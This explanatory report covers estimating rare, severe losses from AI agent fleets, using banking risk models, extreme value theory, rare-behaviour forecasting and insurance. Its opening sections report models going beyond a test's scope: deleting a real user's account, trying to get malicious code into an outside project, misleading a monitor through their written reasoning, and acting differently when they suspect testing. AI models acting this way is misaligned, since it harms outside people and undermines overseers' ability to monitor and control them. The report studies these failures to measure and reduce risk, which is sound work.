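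Another classifier decides whether to block each action a coding agent proposes. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. Anthropic suggests the internal model's run may have looked too much like a normal exercise.

Adding history may not solve the problem, because the history can be misleading. Anthropic took the tool results from a Mythos 5 run and showed them one at a time to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly described only about 1% that way in its written reasoning.

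That reasoning also misled a monitor, which flagged about 1% of the run's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could not. But removing the reasoning would have made the monitor worse in the internal model's incident, where the monitor raised an alarm only because the model had described the harm. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and act on a warning from either, but this would produce more false alarms.

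The chance of a harmful action also changed during the run. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic reminded it of the exercise's limits immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when three turns came between the reminder and the action.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a related incident in July 2026, though internet access was deliberate this time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code accepted into a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test.

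UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted from the incident. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the first sign of trouble came when the security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run with simulated tools. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sampled run, even though when asked separately it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. A model can therefore rate an action correctly in isolation and still take it in the middle of a long task.

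Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how far each progressed towards a similar attack. All eight often investigated an outside party, a step that had no harmful effect in itself. The share of runs that reached the final stage ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 to 60% for Mythos 5. A score for the investigation alone would therefore be a poor predictor of how the run would end.

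These rates may not carry over to real deployments. Newer Claude models often suspected that they were being tested, which may explain some of their restraint. GPT-5.5 mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason for not going further, so its rate might rise where the obstacles are smaller.

### Disasters in a single action

Some steps are dangerous regardless of what came before them. In the run that Anthropic examined most closely, Opus 4.7 deleted a user's account on the real company's service. An action score could have caught that step, because deleting an account on a live service deserves a check even when the agent has permission to use the service. An action score could also catch a command to erase a company's main database and its backups.

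Such a check will also stop some legitimate deletions, but this causes little disruption if the commands are rare. If a fleet issues 200 commands a year that could erase a database, one person can review them all. Reviewing every irreversible action would be much harder. Irreversible actions made up 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's study. At that rate, a fleet that takes 10 million actions a year would take 80,000 irreversible ones, or about 220 a day.

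Opus 4.7 also read data about the real company's users during the same run. A check on deletions would not have stopped this, since reading user records is routine for an agent with permission to do it.

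## Estimating rare severe losses from limited records

The hypothetical fleet destroys its main database and backups once in every billion actions. A real company would not know that rate and would have to estimate it from a log that almost certainly contains no such failure.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose each action has the same independent probability p of a severe failure. The chance of n actions in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

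p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean record of that length would occur less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a drug trial finds no cases of a feared side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 people, and warns that finding no cases doesn't establish that a treatment is safe. The table applies the rule to the fleet, which takes 10 million actions a year. Each severe failure would cost $100 million.

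| Clean record | Actions | Upper bound on the severe rate | Expected yearly loss at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 million | 3 in 10 million | $300 million |
| 10 years | 100 million | 3 in 100 million | $30 million |
| 300 years | 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | $1 million |

Confirming the true rate would therefore take 300 years without a severe failure. If one occurred in that time, the number of actions required would rise to about 4.7 billion.

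The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. After one year without a severe failure, a company that budgeted for the bound would set aside 300 times the fleet's true expected loss from such failures.

The bound can also be too low because it counts a data leak that nobody noticed as a success and treats every action as a separate trial. Suppose severe failures come only from faulty software updates, and the company installs 50 updates a year. A year without severe failures then provides only 50 trials, so up to about 6% of updates could be faulty, however many actions the fleet took.

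Three hundred companies that each log 10 million actions a year could collect 3 billion actions in a single year by pooling their logs. Banks with too few large losses of their own similarly pooled their loss records.

### What banks do instead

Banks are severely short of the records needed to estimate rare losses. *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (Shevchenko and Peters, 2013) calculates how many losses a bank would need to estimate the 99.9% quantile, the loss that only one in 1,000 exceeds, directly from its data. For one lognormal severity distribution, estimating it to within 10% takes 140,986 losses. With 1,000 losses, the margin of error is larger than the quantile itself. To estimate the 99.9% VaR for a whole year, a bank with ten losses a year would need about a million losses, or 100,000 years of records.

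Horbenko and colleagues note that in a sample of 5,000 losses, five anomalous losses are enough to make an estimate of the 99.9% quantile meaningless, because only about five losses lie above that quantile.

Banks can supplement their limited records with other banks' losses. Commercial databases collect publicly reported losses above $1 million, and ORX's members share theirs above €20,000. But a loss that occurred at a global bank may be impossible at a small one. The records also have a survival bias because data from banks that collapsed are usually missing, so the worst losses are the most likely to be absent.

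Banks also ask their own experts to imagine severe losses. Shevchenko and Peters report that experts understand questions about how often a loss above a given size might occur, but many would struggle with questions about the parameters of a distribution. Two answers about frequency are enough to define a power law. If an expert expects a loss above $1 million once in 10 years and one above $10 million once in 100 years, the tail index is 1 and the once-in-1,000-years loss is $100 million. Few people could say with confidence whether the second answer should be 100 years or 50, but with 50 the index would be 0.7 and the once-in-1,000-years loss about $730 million.

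A third method is peaks over threshold, which Moscadelli used on the losses of 89 banks. For losses above a threshold u, the generalised Pareto distribution is

P(X − u > y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale and ξ, when positive, is 1 divided by the tail index. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of very large observations, justifies this curve for most standard distributions if the threshold is high enough. If m losses a year exceed the threshold on average, the single-loss approximation becomes

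VaR at level q ≈ u + (β/ξ) × ((m / (1 − q))^ξ − 1)

Suppose a company has 50 losses above $100,000 in ten years, so m is 5, and the fit gives a β of $100,000 and a ξ of 1. The 99.9% VaR is then $500 million. With 50 losses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.28. Values of 0.8 and 1.2 are both within one standard error of the estimate, and they give VaRs of $114 million and $2.3 billion.

A log of 10 million actions may contain only 50 observations useful for estimating extreme losses. Lowering the threshold for what counts as extreme would bring in more losses, but they might be routine errors that have little to do with disasters. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes the same limit for machine learning, where extreme value methods use only the small part of a dataset that is relevant to the extremes.

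### Combining records with opinion

Some banks merged these sources with weights that an expert simply chose. Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2006), in *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference*, calculate the weights instead. The expert supplies a yearly rate of loss events and a measure of confidence in it, which can be expressed as c, the number of years of records that the opinion is worth. After n years of actual records,

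estimated rate = w × observed rate + (1 − w) × expert's rate

w = n / (n + c)

In one example, an event with a true rate of once in 100 years happens to occur in the first two years of a bank's records. Based on the records alone, the estimated rate is once every two years. If the expert's estimate is once in 100 years, the combined estimate is once in 51 years when c is 100 and once in 11 years when c is 10.

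The same updating method works for the tail index, and the expert can revise their opinion whenever the bank introduces a new control. For losses above a high threshold, *A "Toy" Model for Operational Risk Quantification using Credibility Theory* (Bühlmann, Shevchenko and Wüthrich, 2009) extends the approach to three sources: a bank's own losses, industry losses and expert opinion.

For the rarest failures, the estimate is mostly opinion. Suppose the fleet's managers believe that severe failures occur once in 100 years, with c again at 100. Ten years without a severe failure would lower the estimate only to once in 110 years. The formula is still useful because it shows how much weight the managers' opinion carries, so others can ask them to defend it.

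### How unstable the 99.9% figure is

Larsen (2015), in *Operational Risk Models and Maximum Likelihood Estimation Error for Small Sample-Sizes*, measured how far off an estimate can be even when the modeller has chosen the right kind of distribution. Larsen fitted several distributions to real losses from ORX members and treated each fitted curve as the truth. Larsen then drew artificial samples of losses above €100,000 from each curve, refitted the distribution to every sample and calculated the 99.9% VaR, repeating this 40,000 times for each sample size. The table gives the range that contained the middle 90% of the errors.

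| Large losses in the sample | Lognormal | Pareto | Generalised beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −56% to +114% | −70% to +269% | −89% to +2,170% |
| 500 | −30% to +42% | −43% to +77% | −75% to +325% |
| 2,500 | −15% to +17% | −22% to +29% | −45% to +102% |

For the Pareto distribution, the true VaR was €213 million. With 100 large losses, one estimate in 20 was below about €64 million and one in 20 was above about €786 million. The generalised beta distribution has four parameters, which let it fit many shapes of data but also make its estimates vary so much.

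Larsen suggests that a bank set its own standard for stability and calculate how many losses it needs to meet it. If no more than one estimate in ten may exceed the true value by more than 30%, the bank in this case needs about 500 large losses with a lognormal distribution and about 1,500 with a Pareto. No public collection of agent losses comes close to either number.

All these errors arise even when the modeller knows the right distribution, which is rarely the case. Five distributions fitted to the same losses gave VaRs from €14 million to €415 million. The lowest came from the Weibull distribution, which gave the most stable estimates but understated the largest losses in the data, so a stable estimate can still be far too low.

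### When small failures predict large ones

Companies have far more records of small failures than of large ones, and can sometimes use the small ones to estimate how often large ones will occur. Suppose an agent occasionally misplaces the decimal point in a payment, and in a year makes 1,000 errors above $1,000, 100 above $10,000 and 10 above $100,000. The same mistake causes errors of every size, and the size depends only on the payment involved, so it is reasonable to expect about one error a year above $1 million if the agent handles payments that large.

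The invented fleet does not follow a single power law. It has about 10,000 failures a year that cost at least $50 and about 10 that cost at least $20,000. A power law through these two points has a tail index of 1.15 and predicts a failure of at least $100 million once in about 1,800 years, but the true rate is once in 100 years. The prediction fails because sending a customer the wrong form and erasing a database have different causes, and the frequency of the first does not limit the frequency of the second. With other invented rates, the power law could just as easily have overestimated the frequency of such large losses.

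A practical way to check whether small failures are evidence about large ones is to ask whether the same safeguard would prevent both. Validating payment amounts, for example, would stop decimal errors of every size. Better form templates would prevent minor form errors but would not stop an agent from deleting a database. Blocked attempts to delete the database are much better evidence about that risk, even though they cause no loss, because they share a cause with a successful deletion.

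### Forecasting a model's worst responses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied extreme value theory directly to models. A developer might test a model on 1,000 prompts and then receive billions from users. The researchers estimated each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds badly if it receives the prompt once, rather than recording only whether it did. A prompt that has never caused a bad response can still have a probability of one in a million, and the highest probabilities in the test set can be used to forecast the higher ones expected among users' prompts.

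The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score and takes the ten highest scores from the test. It then fits a straight line:

score = −log(−log p)

log(share of prompts with a higher score) = a × score + b

Extending the line gives the score that one prompt in 10,000, or one in a million, should exceed. The invented example below uses measurements at the first two levels to calculate the other three.

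| Share of prompts | Elicitation probability they exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 billion (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 60 (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions for making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 prompts were used to forecast for 90,000. Overall, 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal curve to all the scores.

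They also found that the chance of at least one harmful response can be high even when no single prompt is very dangerous.

These were good results for the time, but the tests covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation. Jones and colleagues also assumed that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and they acknowledge that attackers who change their methods break this assumption.

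### Why a rare kind of input defeats the forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the same method on real user prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of conversations. The bad behaviour was starting a response with an offensive word. They tested eleven models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and the forecast was too low for all of them. With 44 test prompts, and at the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the typical shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 to 246. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

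A test set of 44 is very small, and more data can help. In a separate experiment that used a similar measure on one of the models, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts but slightly too high with 5,000. Because the error can go in either direction, it is hard to correct with a standard safety margin.

Their analysis divides the forecast error into three parts. The first is noise from having only a few high scores, which tends to make the forecast too high. The second arises because the tail may curve away from the straight line, in either direction. The third and most dangerous comes from a kind of input that is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in deployment.

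Suppose one prompt in 100 million is of a kind that makes a model very likely to comply with a harmful request. A test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment that receives ten billion prompts would get about 100. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts. Extending the line through those scores describes how the model would respond to more extreme ordinary prompts, not the rare kind, just as the line through the fleet's small failures described more expensive small failures.

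Comparing test traffic with real traffic may not reveal how they differ at the extremes. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions of scores can be almost identical by common overall measures and still have an arbitrarily large gap at the extremes, if the deployment is large enough. A company could match its test prompts closely to last month's logs and still miss the rare inputs that lead to severe losses.

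### Training models to fail more predictably

No forecasting method that uses only ordinary inputs can succeed if those inputs contain no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, forecast the worst deployment scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

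This creates a problem, because a model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run without a safeguard against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of the model leaking a secret rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method blocks any adjustment that would improve the forecast by raising a risk score.

One test of the training method used a game where a model must keep a password secret while users try to extract it. A few prompts contained attacks optimised against the model, and these were rare enough that the small test set usually had none. The method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, while training the model only to leak less cut it by a factor of less than 6. In a simulated grid with hidden groups of rare, trap-filled layouts, the method cut the error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary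 training to do the task well.

The evidence from real prompts is weaker. In the first runs on toxic prompts, forecasts improved greatly, but the trained models had stopped giving usable answers. Most of the replies checked consisted of asterisks, so Schwarzer and Niekum do not count those runs as evidence. A gentler version kept the model working normally, cut the forecast error by a factor of 3.2, and improved the forecasts on 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

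The method also needs examples of the rare inputs during training, because the simulated deployment has to contain them. It can make a known kind of attack easier to forecast from a small test, but there is no evidence that it helps with attacks nobody anticipated.

### Sampling rare outputs

The same prompt can produce a safe response 9,999 times and a harmful one the next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once with its most likely output. Over 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of the requests.

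Taking 10,000 samples for every prompt takes a lot of compute, so one method uses importance sampling. It alters the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that often produces harmful responses. It then samples from that version and weights each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful response once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version gives it once in 10. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, the response appears about 50 times. Each appearance counts as one-thousandth, so the estimate is 0.05 in 500, or one in 10,000.

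This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeated sampling from the original model, but its estimates were very sensitive to wording. The worst of 25 ordinary rewrites of one request raised the model Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful response from about one in a million to 19%. A probability for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when users word the same request differently.

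Angell and colleagues also accurately predicted the worst case among 70% of the rewritten requests using estimates for the other 30%. They split the rewrites at random, so both groups would have contained versions of the same requests, and the experiment did not test new kinds of input. Their experiments covered single responses, not long runs of actions, and relied on another model to judge what was harmful.

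In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion, which is the fleet's rate of severe failure. They adjust the model's weights to make the event more common, while checking that a few samples don't dominate the estimate. For one family of events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, this method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included.

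The accuracy was modest by ordinary standards, but far better than a log with no severe losses could provide. On the smaller of two models, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for the rarest events were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Both models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the researchers chose events whose true probabilities they could check. The method also estimates the risk for only one fixed input, so a company would have to repeat it across the inputs its agents receive.

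*SCARCE* (2026) accounts for the mix of inputs by estimating the chance of a policy violation per turn when a stated share of users are attackers. It builds on subset simulation, which breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. If each of nine steps has a 10% chance given the one before, the final event has a one-in-a-billion chance, which the simulation can estimate without waiting for the event to occur in direct sampling. *SCARCE* learns from data which outcomes are closer to failure, so an expert does not have to define the steps.

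The overall violation rate depends heavily on the stated share of attackers, which the model does not determine. If attackers cause a violation once in 10,000 turns and other users once in 10 million, the overall rate is about 1.1 per million turns when 1% of users are attackers and 10 per million when 10% are.

### From a probability to a loss

These methods estimate how likely a behaviour is, but not how much it would cost. Suppose a company learns that its agents try to delete the main database once in 50 million actions, or about once in five years across the fleet. The loss would be zero if the agent lacked permission, perhaps $20,000 if the company could restore a backup, and $100 million if the backups were gone too. The expected yearly loss could therefore be anywhere from zero to $20 million, depending on facts about the company's systems that no test of the model would uncover.

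*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating both halves by combining imagined scenarios with insurance underwriting. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those nobody has yet imagined. Loss records cover only the first group, and analysts tend to assume that the future will resemble it.

This approach is modelled on an exercise that American insurers already carry out. A federal terrorism insurance programme sent them a description of an imaginary car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, including the amount of radioactive caesium, the time of day and the wind. Insurers had to estimate the losses from property damage, business interruption and injured workers' claims. No such attack had occurred, but the description was specific enough for them to estimate what it would cost.

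For AI, one team would write detailed scenarios and a team of underwriters would assign each scenario a probability and a range of losses. Decision-makers would then combine the results in a frequency and severity model, and the teams would repeat the process as systems changed. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the two teams independent. They also argue that the exercise can reduce excessive pessimism, because a frightening story may look much less likely once someone has to spell out every step.

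The proposal is theoretical, and nobody has compared its estimates with real AI losses. The estimates still leave out any catastrophe that the scenario writers fail to imagine. Their probabilities are also less reliable than their loss amounts. A company can estimate the cost of losing its database fairly well from its daily revenue, its contracts and the cost of rebuilding its records, but it would have little more than judgement to estimate the probability. If one underwriter estimated one such loss every 10 years and another estimated one every 100, a year without a loss would hardly help to choose between them, because it has a 90% chance under the first rate and a 99% chance under the second. Ten years without a loss would have chances of 37% and 90%, which begins to favour the lower rate, provided the company was still running much the same agents.

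## What the system-level figure can be used to decide

Even a rough estimate can settle some decisions if a company reports it in a form suited to those decisions. For the hypothetical fleet of agents, the same loss distribution gives an expected loss of $1.7 million a year, a 99% VaR of $0.99 million and a 99% expected shortfall (ES) of $100.7 million. A manager would probably approve the fleet after seeing only the VaR, but might shut it down after seeing only the ES.

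### Matching the summary to the decision

Expected loss is the right figure for setting a price. The fleet's expected loss is 17 cents per action, so a company that earns 20 cents per action after its other costs gains $300,000 a year on average. It makes about $1.3 million in an ordinary year and loses about $99 million in a year when an agent destroys the main database. A very large company could accept that risk, but a company with $20 million in assets would go bankrupt the first time it happened, so the average is a poor guide for the smaller company.

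VaR is useful for deciding how much cash to keep at hand. With $1 million in reserve, the company could pay for the fleet's losses in about 99% of years. To limit the damage in the remaining years, it needs ES or the full curve of loss against probability:

| Yearly loss above | Chance in a year |
|---|---|
| $0.7 million | About 50% |
| $1 million | About 1% |
| $10 million | About 1% |
| $100 million | About 1% |
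| $200 million | About 0.005% |

The curve is almost flat between $1 million and $100 million because a year with a loss above $1 million is nearly always a year with a severe failure. Insurance that pays up to $10 million would therefore leave the company with a bill of about $90 million in almost every such year. Neither the VaR nor the ES would show this. But a curve is harder to turn into a rule, and its values for the largest losses depend on the least reliable part of the estimate.

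### A limit that VaR meets and ES does not

Nagaraj and Lee set a $2,500 limit on financial loss at the 99% level in their simulated customer sessions. Without safeguards, the 99% VaR is about $17,000 and the 99% ES is about $166,000, so the deployment exceeds the limit by either measure.

The company then adds two safeguards. Human reviewers check the most suspicious actions and block 90% of the harmful ones they see, and better recovery tools reverse more of the damage and narrow its reach. As the company strengthens both together, the VaR falls below the $2,500 limit, but the ES levels off above it.

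The difference comes from irreversible transfers, which have a median size of $80,000. Review alone can't reduce their rate below about 6.6 per 10,000 sessions. The 99% VaR doesn't reflect losses that rare, but an $80,000 loss at that rate adds about $5,300 to the 99% ES, more than twice the limit.

A deployment with a million sessions a year would still make about 660 irreversible transfers, costing roughly $53 million at $80,000 each. Nagaraj and Lee also tried a rule that allowed an irreversible catastrophe in at most one session in 1,000. The deployment would pass that rule too, so they conclude that a small probability per session is not a meaningful safeguard at this scale.

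ES leads to the better decision here, but a limit on the ES of one session has the same weakness. If sessions had no other losses, a $2,500 limit would allow an irreversible loss of $50,000 in one of every 2,000 sessions. Over a million sessions, that is 500 losses totaling $25 million. A company concerned with yearly losses has to limit the year's total and calculate from that how much each session may contribute.

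### Why agent harm has no equivalent of bank capital

A bank that finds its estimated losses too high can hold more capital. Nagaraj and Lee argue that a company deploying agents has no equivalent remedy, partly because lost money, leaked data and broken rules have no common unit.

Safeguards also aren't interchangeable the way dollars of capital are. A dollar of capital can cover losses from a bad trade or a computer failure, but spare reviewer time can't restore a deleted file. The amount of harm a safeguard removes can also vary with how much of it is already in place. In the simulation, the first units of review capacity reduced the 99% VaR by about $4,056 each, and the last by only $589, because review had already caught most of what it could.

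Their strongest point is that money can't reverse some harms, such as the leak of a medical record.

A set of acceptable combinations of two safeguards, review and recovery capacity, therefore replaces the single capital figure. An acceptable combination keeps financial loss within $2,500 and scores within 6 points on each of two indexes, one for data exposure and one for compliance breaches. With VaR as the financial measure, 53% of the tested combinations met every limit, and 38% did so against a stronger attacker. Below a certain level of review, no amount of recovery capacity was enough. With ES as the financial measure, no combination could meet all the limits.

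Separate limits also clarify who is responsible for each judgement. Nagaraj and Lee suggest that the finance department set the limit on money, the security chief the limit on data and the compliance department the limit on breaches. Accepting more of one harm to reduce another would need approval from a company-wide risk committee or the board.

The argument about irreversibility is weaker as an objection to holding reserves. A bank's capital pays for losses without reversing them, and liability insurers routinely pay for deaths and injuries that nobody can undo. A reserve can compensate the patient whose record leaked and keep the clinic in business, but it can't make the leak acceptable to the patient. A company therefore still needs a limit on how often leaks may happen, however much money it holds.

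### The case for prevention

Nagaraj and Lee prove that, under certain assumptions, the only way to meet a strict limit on irreversible harm is to remove the agent's ability to take actions that could cause it, for example by denying the agent permission to make irreversible transfers.

The proof divides financial losses into recoverable and irreversible ones. Unlimited review and recovery could reduce the recoverable losses to zero. The crucial assumption is that neither safeguard affects the irreversible losses. If an irreversible event has probability p and costs at least θ, then the ES at level q that remains is

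ES ≥ θ × p / (1 − q)

as long as p is no greater than 1 − q. In their example, θ is $50,000, p is about 0.59% and q is 99%, which gives a minimum of about $29,700. The simulated figure is $147,979, because many transfers are much larger than $50,000. Both are far above the $2,500 limit.

A designer can calculate this minimum before building anything, using only estimates of p and θ. When Nagaraj and Lee add prevention as a third safeguard, the cheapest acceptable design removes 99% of the irreversible actions, even though prevention costs more than three times as much per unit as either of the other two.

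The assumption that review can't stop an irreversible action is often false. A person who has to approve a transfer before it goes through can refuse it, and the reviewers in Nagaraj and Lee's own first simulation do block some irreversible transfers. They acknowledge that if review blocks a share b of these actions, the minimum shrinks to (1 − b) of its original size. The same reduction applies to the simulated figure:

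| Share blocked by review | Minimum ES | Simulated ES |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $29,700 | $148,000 |
| 90% | $2,970 | $14,800 |
| 95% | $1,490 | $7,400 |
| 99% | $297 | $1,480 |

With review that catches 90% of irreversible transfers, the system would still exceed the limit. Review that catches 99% would meet it and leave about $1,000 for other losses. Two checks that each catch 90% would together catch 99% only if they failed independently.

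The result is therefore a strong argument against relying on ordinary review, but it doesn't prove that only prevention can work. Nagaraj and Lee say each company must defend the assumption for its own system. Prevention may also move a risk instead of removing it. Nagaraj and Lee suggest sending irreversible actions through a separate process with its own authorisation, but the people who run that process can also approve a fraudulent transfer.

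### Charging every action against a reserve

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes pricing agent harm one action at a time. Before an action runs, the system compares it with a safer alternative fixed in advance, such as drafting a large refund for a person to approve. It estimates the extra loss the action could cause, adds a safety margin and deducts the result from a budget. If too little of the budget remains, the system takes the safer alternative or asks a person. It doesn't return the money to the budget when an action turns out to be harmless.

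Each reserve must be large enough to cover the action's loss with a stated probability:

P(loss from action i ≤ reserve i, given the history) ≥ 1 − αᵢ

If the permitted failure chances αᵢ add up to at most α, the union bound guarantees that total losses stay within total reserves with probability at least 1 − α. If an α of 5% is split equally across an episode of 20 actions, each reserve may fall short at most 0.25% of the time.

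Failures need not be independent for the guarantee to hold, but every reserve must be adequate given everything that has already happened, including an attack that has taken over the session. A reserve based on ordinary sessions could be far too small after such an attack. The method therefore moves the problem of dependence into the estimate for each action, where it is just as hard to solve.

Setting a separate reserve for each action also becomes impractical in a large deployment. Suppose the operator of the invented fleet wanted a 99% guarantee for a year of 10 million actions and divided the allowed 1% chance of a shortfall equally among them. Each reserve could then have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of falling short. Moderate failures, which cost $20,000, occur once in a million actions, so every action would need a reserve of $20,000. The total would be $200 billion for a fleet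 with an expected loss of $1.7 million, and the reserves still wouldn't cover the $100 million failure. The total would be much smaller if the system could identify the few actions capable of causing a moderate failure, but the fact that most actions never cause a loss still wouldn't reduce it.

The method is more practical as a limit on single episodes. Chen tested it with three models on two database tasks, running each combination five times. A budget of 500 units prevented all the losses that occurred without the system, because it was too small to allow either of the harmful actions. With a budget of 6,500, two models deleted an important table in all five runs, and the third did so in two of five. The same budget can therefore lead to different losses depending on the model.

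### When small charges add up correctly

Setting a reserve for each action separately gives people a reason to split a large action into small ones. In one of Chen's tests, a $500 refund needed a reserve of 675 units, which exceeded the budget of 500. But ten $50 coupons needed no reserve, because each was within the limit for small payments.

Chen's solution is to base deductions from the budget on E, the total paid to a customer so far. Once E exceeds $50, the cumulative deduction is 1.5 × (E − 50) units. The first coupon uses none of the budget and each of the next nine uses 75 units, so the ten use 675, the same as the refund. The system must also calculate the deduction for the whole set before issuing any coupons. Otherwise, a budget of 500 units would allow the first seven, worth $350.

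Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proves the general result that splitting an action into smaller steps does not reduce the total charge. The charge for each action is the increase it causes in Φ(E), the cumulative charge for a total exposure of E. When the charges for the steps are added, the intermediate terms cancel, as they did for scores based on an episode's full history.

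The proof applies only within one "underwriting boundary", such as one customer's refunds over a fixed period. A customer who spread the coupons across ten accounts would pay nothing unless the system recognised that the accounts belonged together. The proof also assumes that, apart from outside circumstances, the risk of loss depends on past actions only through the running total. This assumption fails for the clinic's agent if the system measures exposure by counting records read and emails sent, since those counts were the same on both days.

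Chen's position on irreversible harm is less strict than Nagaraj and Lee's. Chen writes that reversing an obligation to a third party "cannot be priced at any budget", but the system still assigns reserves to actions that create such obligations and allows them when the budget is large enough. In a replay of 30 recorded airline customer-service runs, raising the budget from 500 to 750 brought some flight bookings within budget, and the measure of potential loss rose from 25 to 356. In 360 replayed database runs, no destructive command ran at a budget of 6,250, but at 6,500, 53% of runs included one.

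A budget can limit how many irreversible actions an agent takes, but a large enough budget will permit any of them. A company that considers one of these actions unacceptable no matter how large the budget is has to prohibit it separately.

### Pooling losses through insurance

Ordinary insurance covers many companies over a year instead of one action at a time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers can price agent losses if they test systems directly, track how much customers use them and share records of incidents. It cites the precedent of nuclear power, where early insurers had very little data but estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years. A government report at the time estimated one per 20,000 reactor-years, but a later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude.

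Agents may be harder to price than reactors because they change much faster. The blueprint predicts that loss data will go out of date within months and recommends using test results in place of some of the missing history. Limited access to incident reports is another obstacle. The EU's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents, but much of that information will be available only to regulators.

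In the blueprint's data, an index of incidents involving advanced AI roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of usage grew about 4.5-fold each year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years. But the number of incidents still roughly quadrupled, and an insurer's payouts depend on that number. The blueprint warns that the data are noisy and that the incident index combines very different kinds of harm.

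Meanwhile, the worst cases became more serious. The blueprint's example from 2022 is an airline chatbot that described a refund policy that didn't exist. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google over false AI-generated claims, which the company said had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts, and families had begun bringing wrongful death cases against AI companies. These are a few prominent cases rather than a measured trend, and some involve chatbots that took no actions.

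Pooling works well when severe failures are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 300 fleets like the invented one and charges each its expected loss of $1.7 million, or $510 million in total. It would expect three severe failures a year, and in 99% of years it would have no more than eight. With eight, its losses for the year would total about $1 billion, or about two years of premiums.

Now suppose all 300 fleets use the same model, and the severe failures come only from a shared fault that occurs once a century. The expected loss is unchanged, but the fault would cost $30 billion at once, nearly 60 years of premiums. This is a realistic concern because, according to the blueprint, three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. Very heavy tails can make pooling ineffective even without a shared fault.

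The blueprint, published in July 2026, describes an insurance market that had barely begun to price these risks. As of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in older policies that didn't mention AI or charge for it. In one survey, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

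Some insurers had responded by excluding AI from their policies. To reduce the risk of many claims at once, insurers were also capping cover at tens of millions of dollars and excluding events such as large outages at model providers. According to the blueprint, insurers could offer billions of dollars in cover by 2030 if they cooperate, but governments would probably bear most of the cost of any catastrophe above about $50 billion.

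For the invented fleet, a policy with a $20 million limit would leave $80 million of a severe failure uncovered. If the policy also excluded failures caused by the model provider, the company might have to pay the full $100 million.
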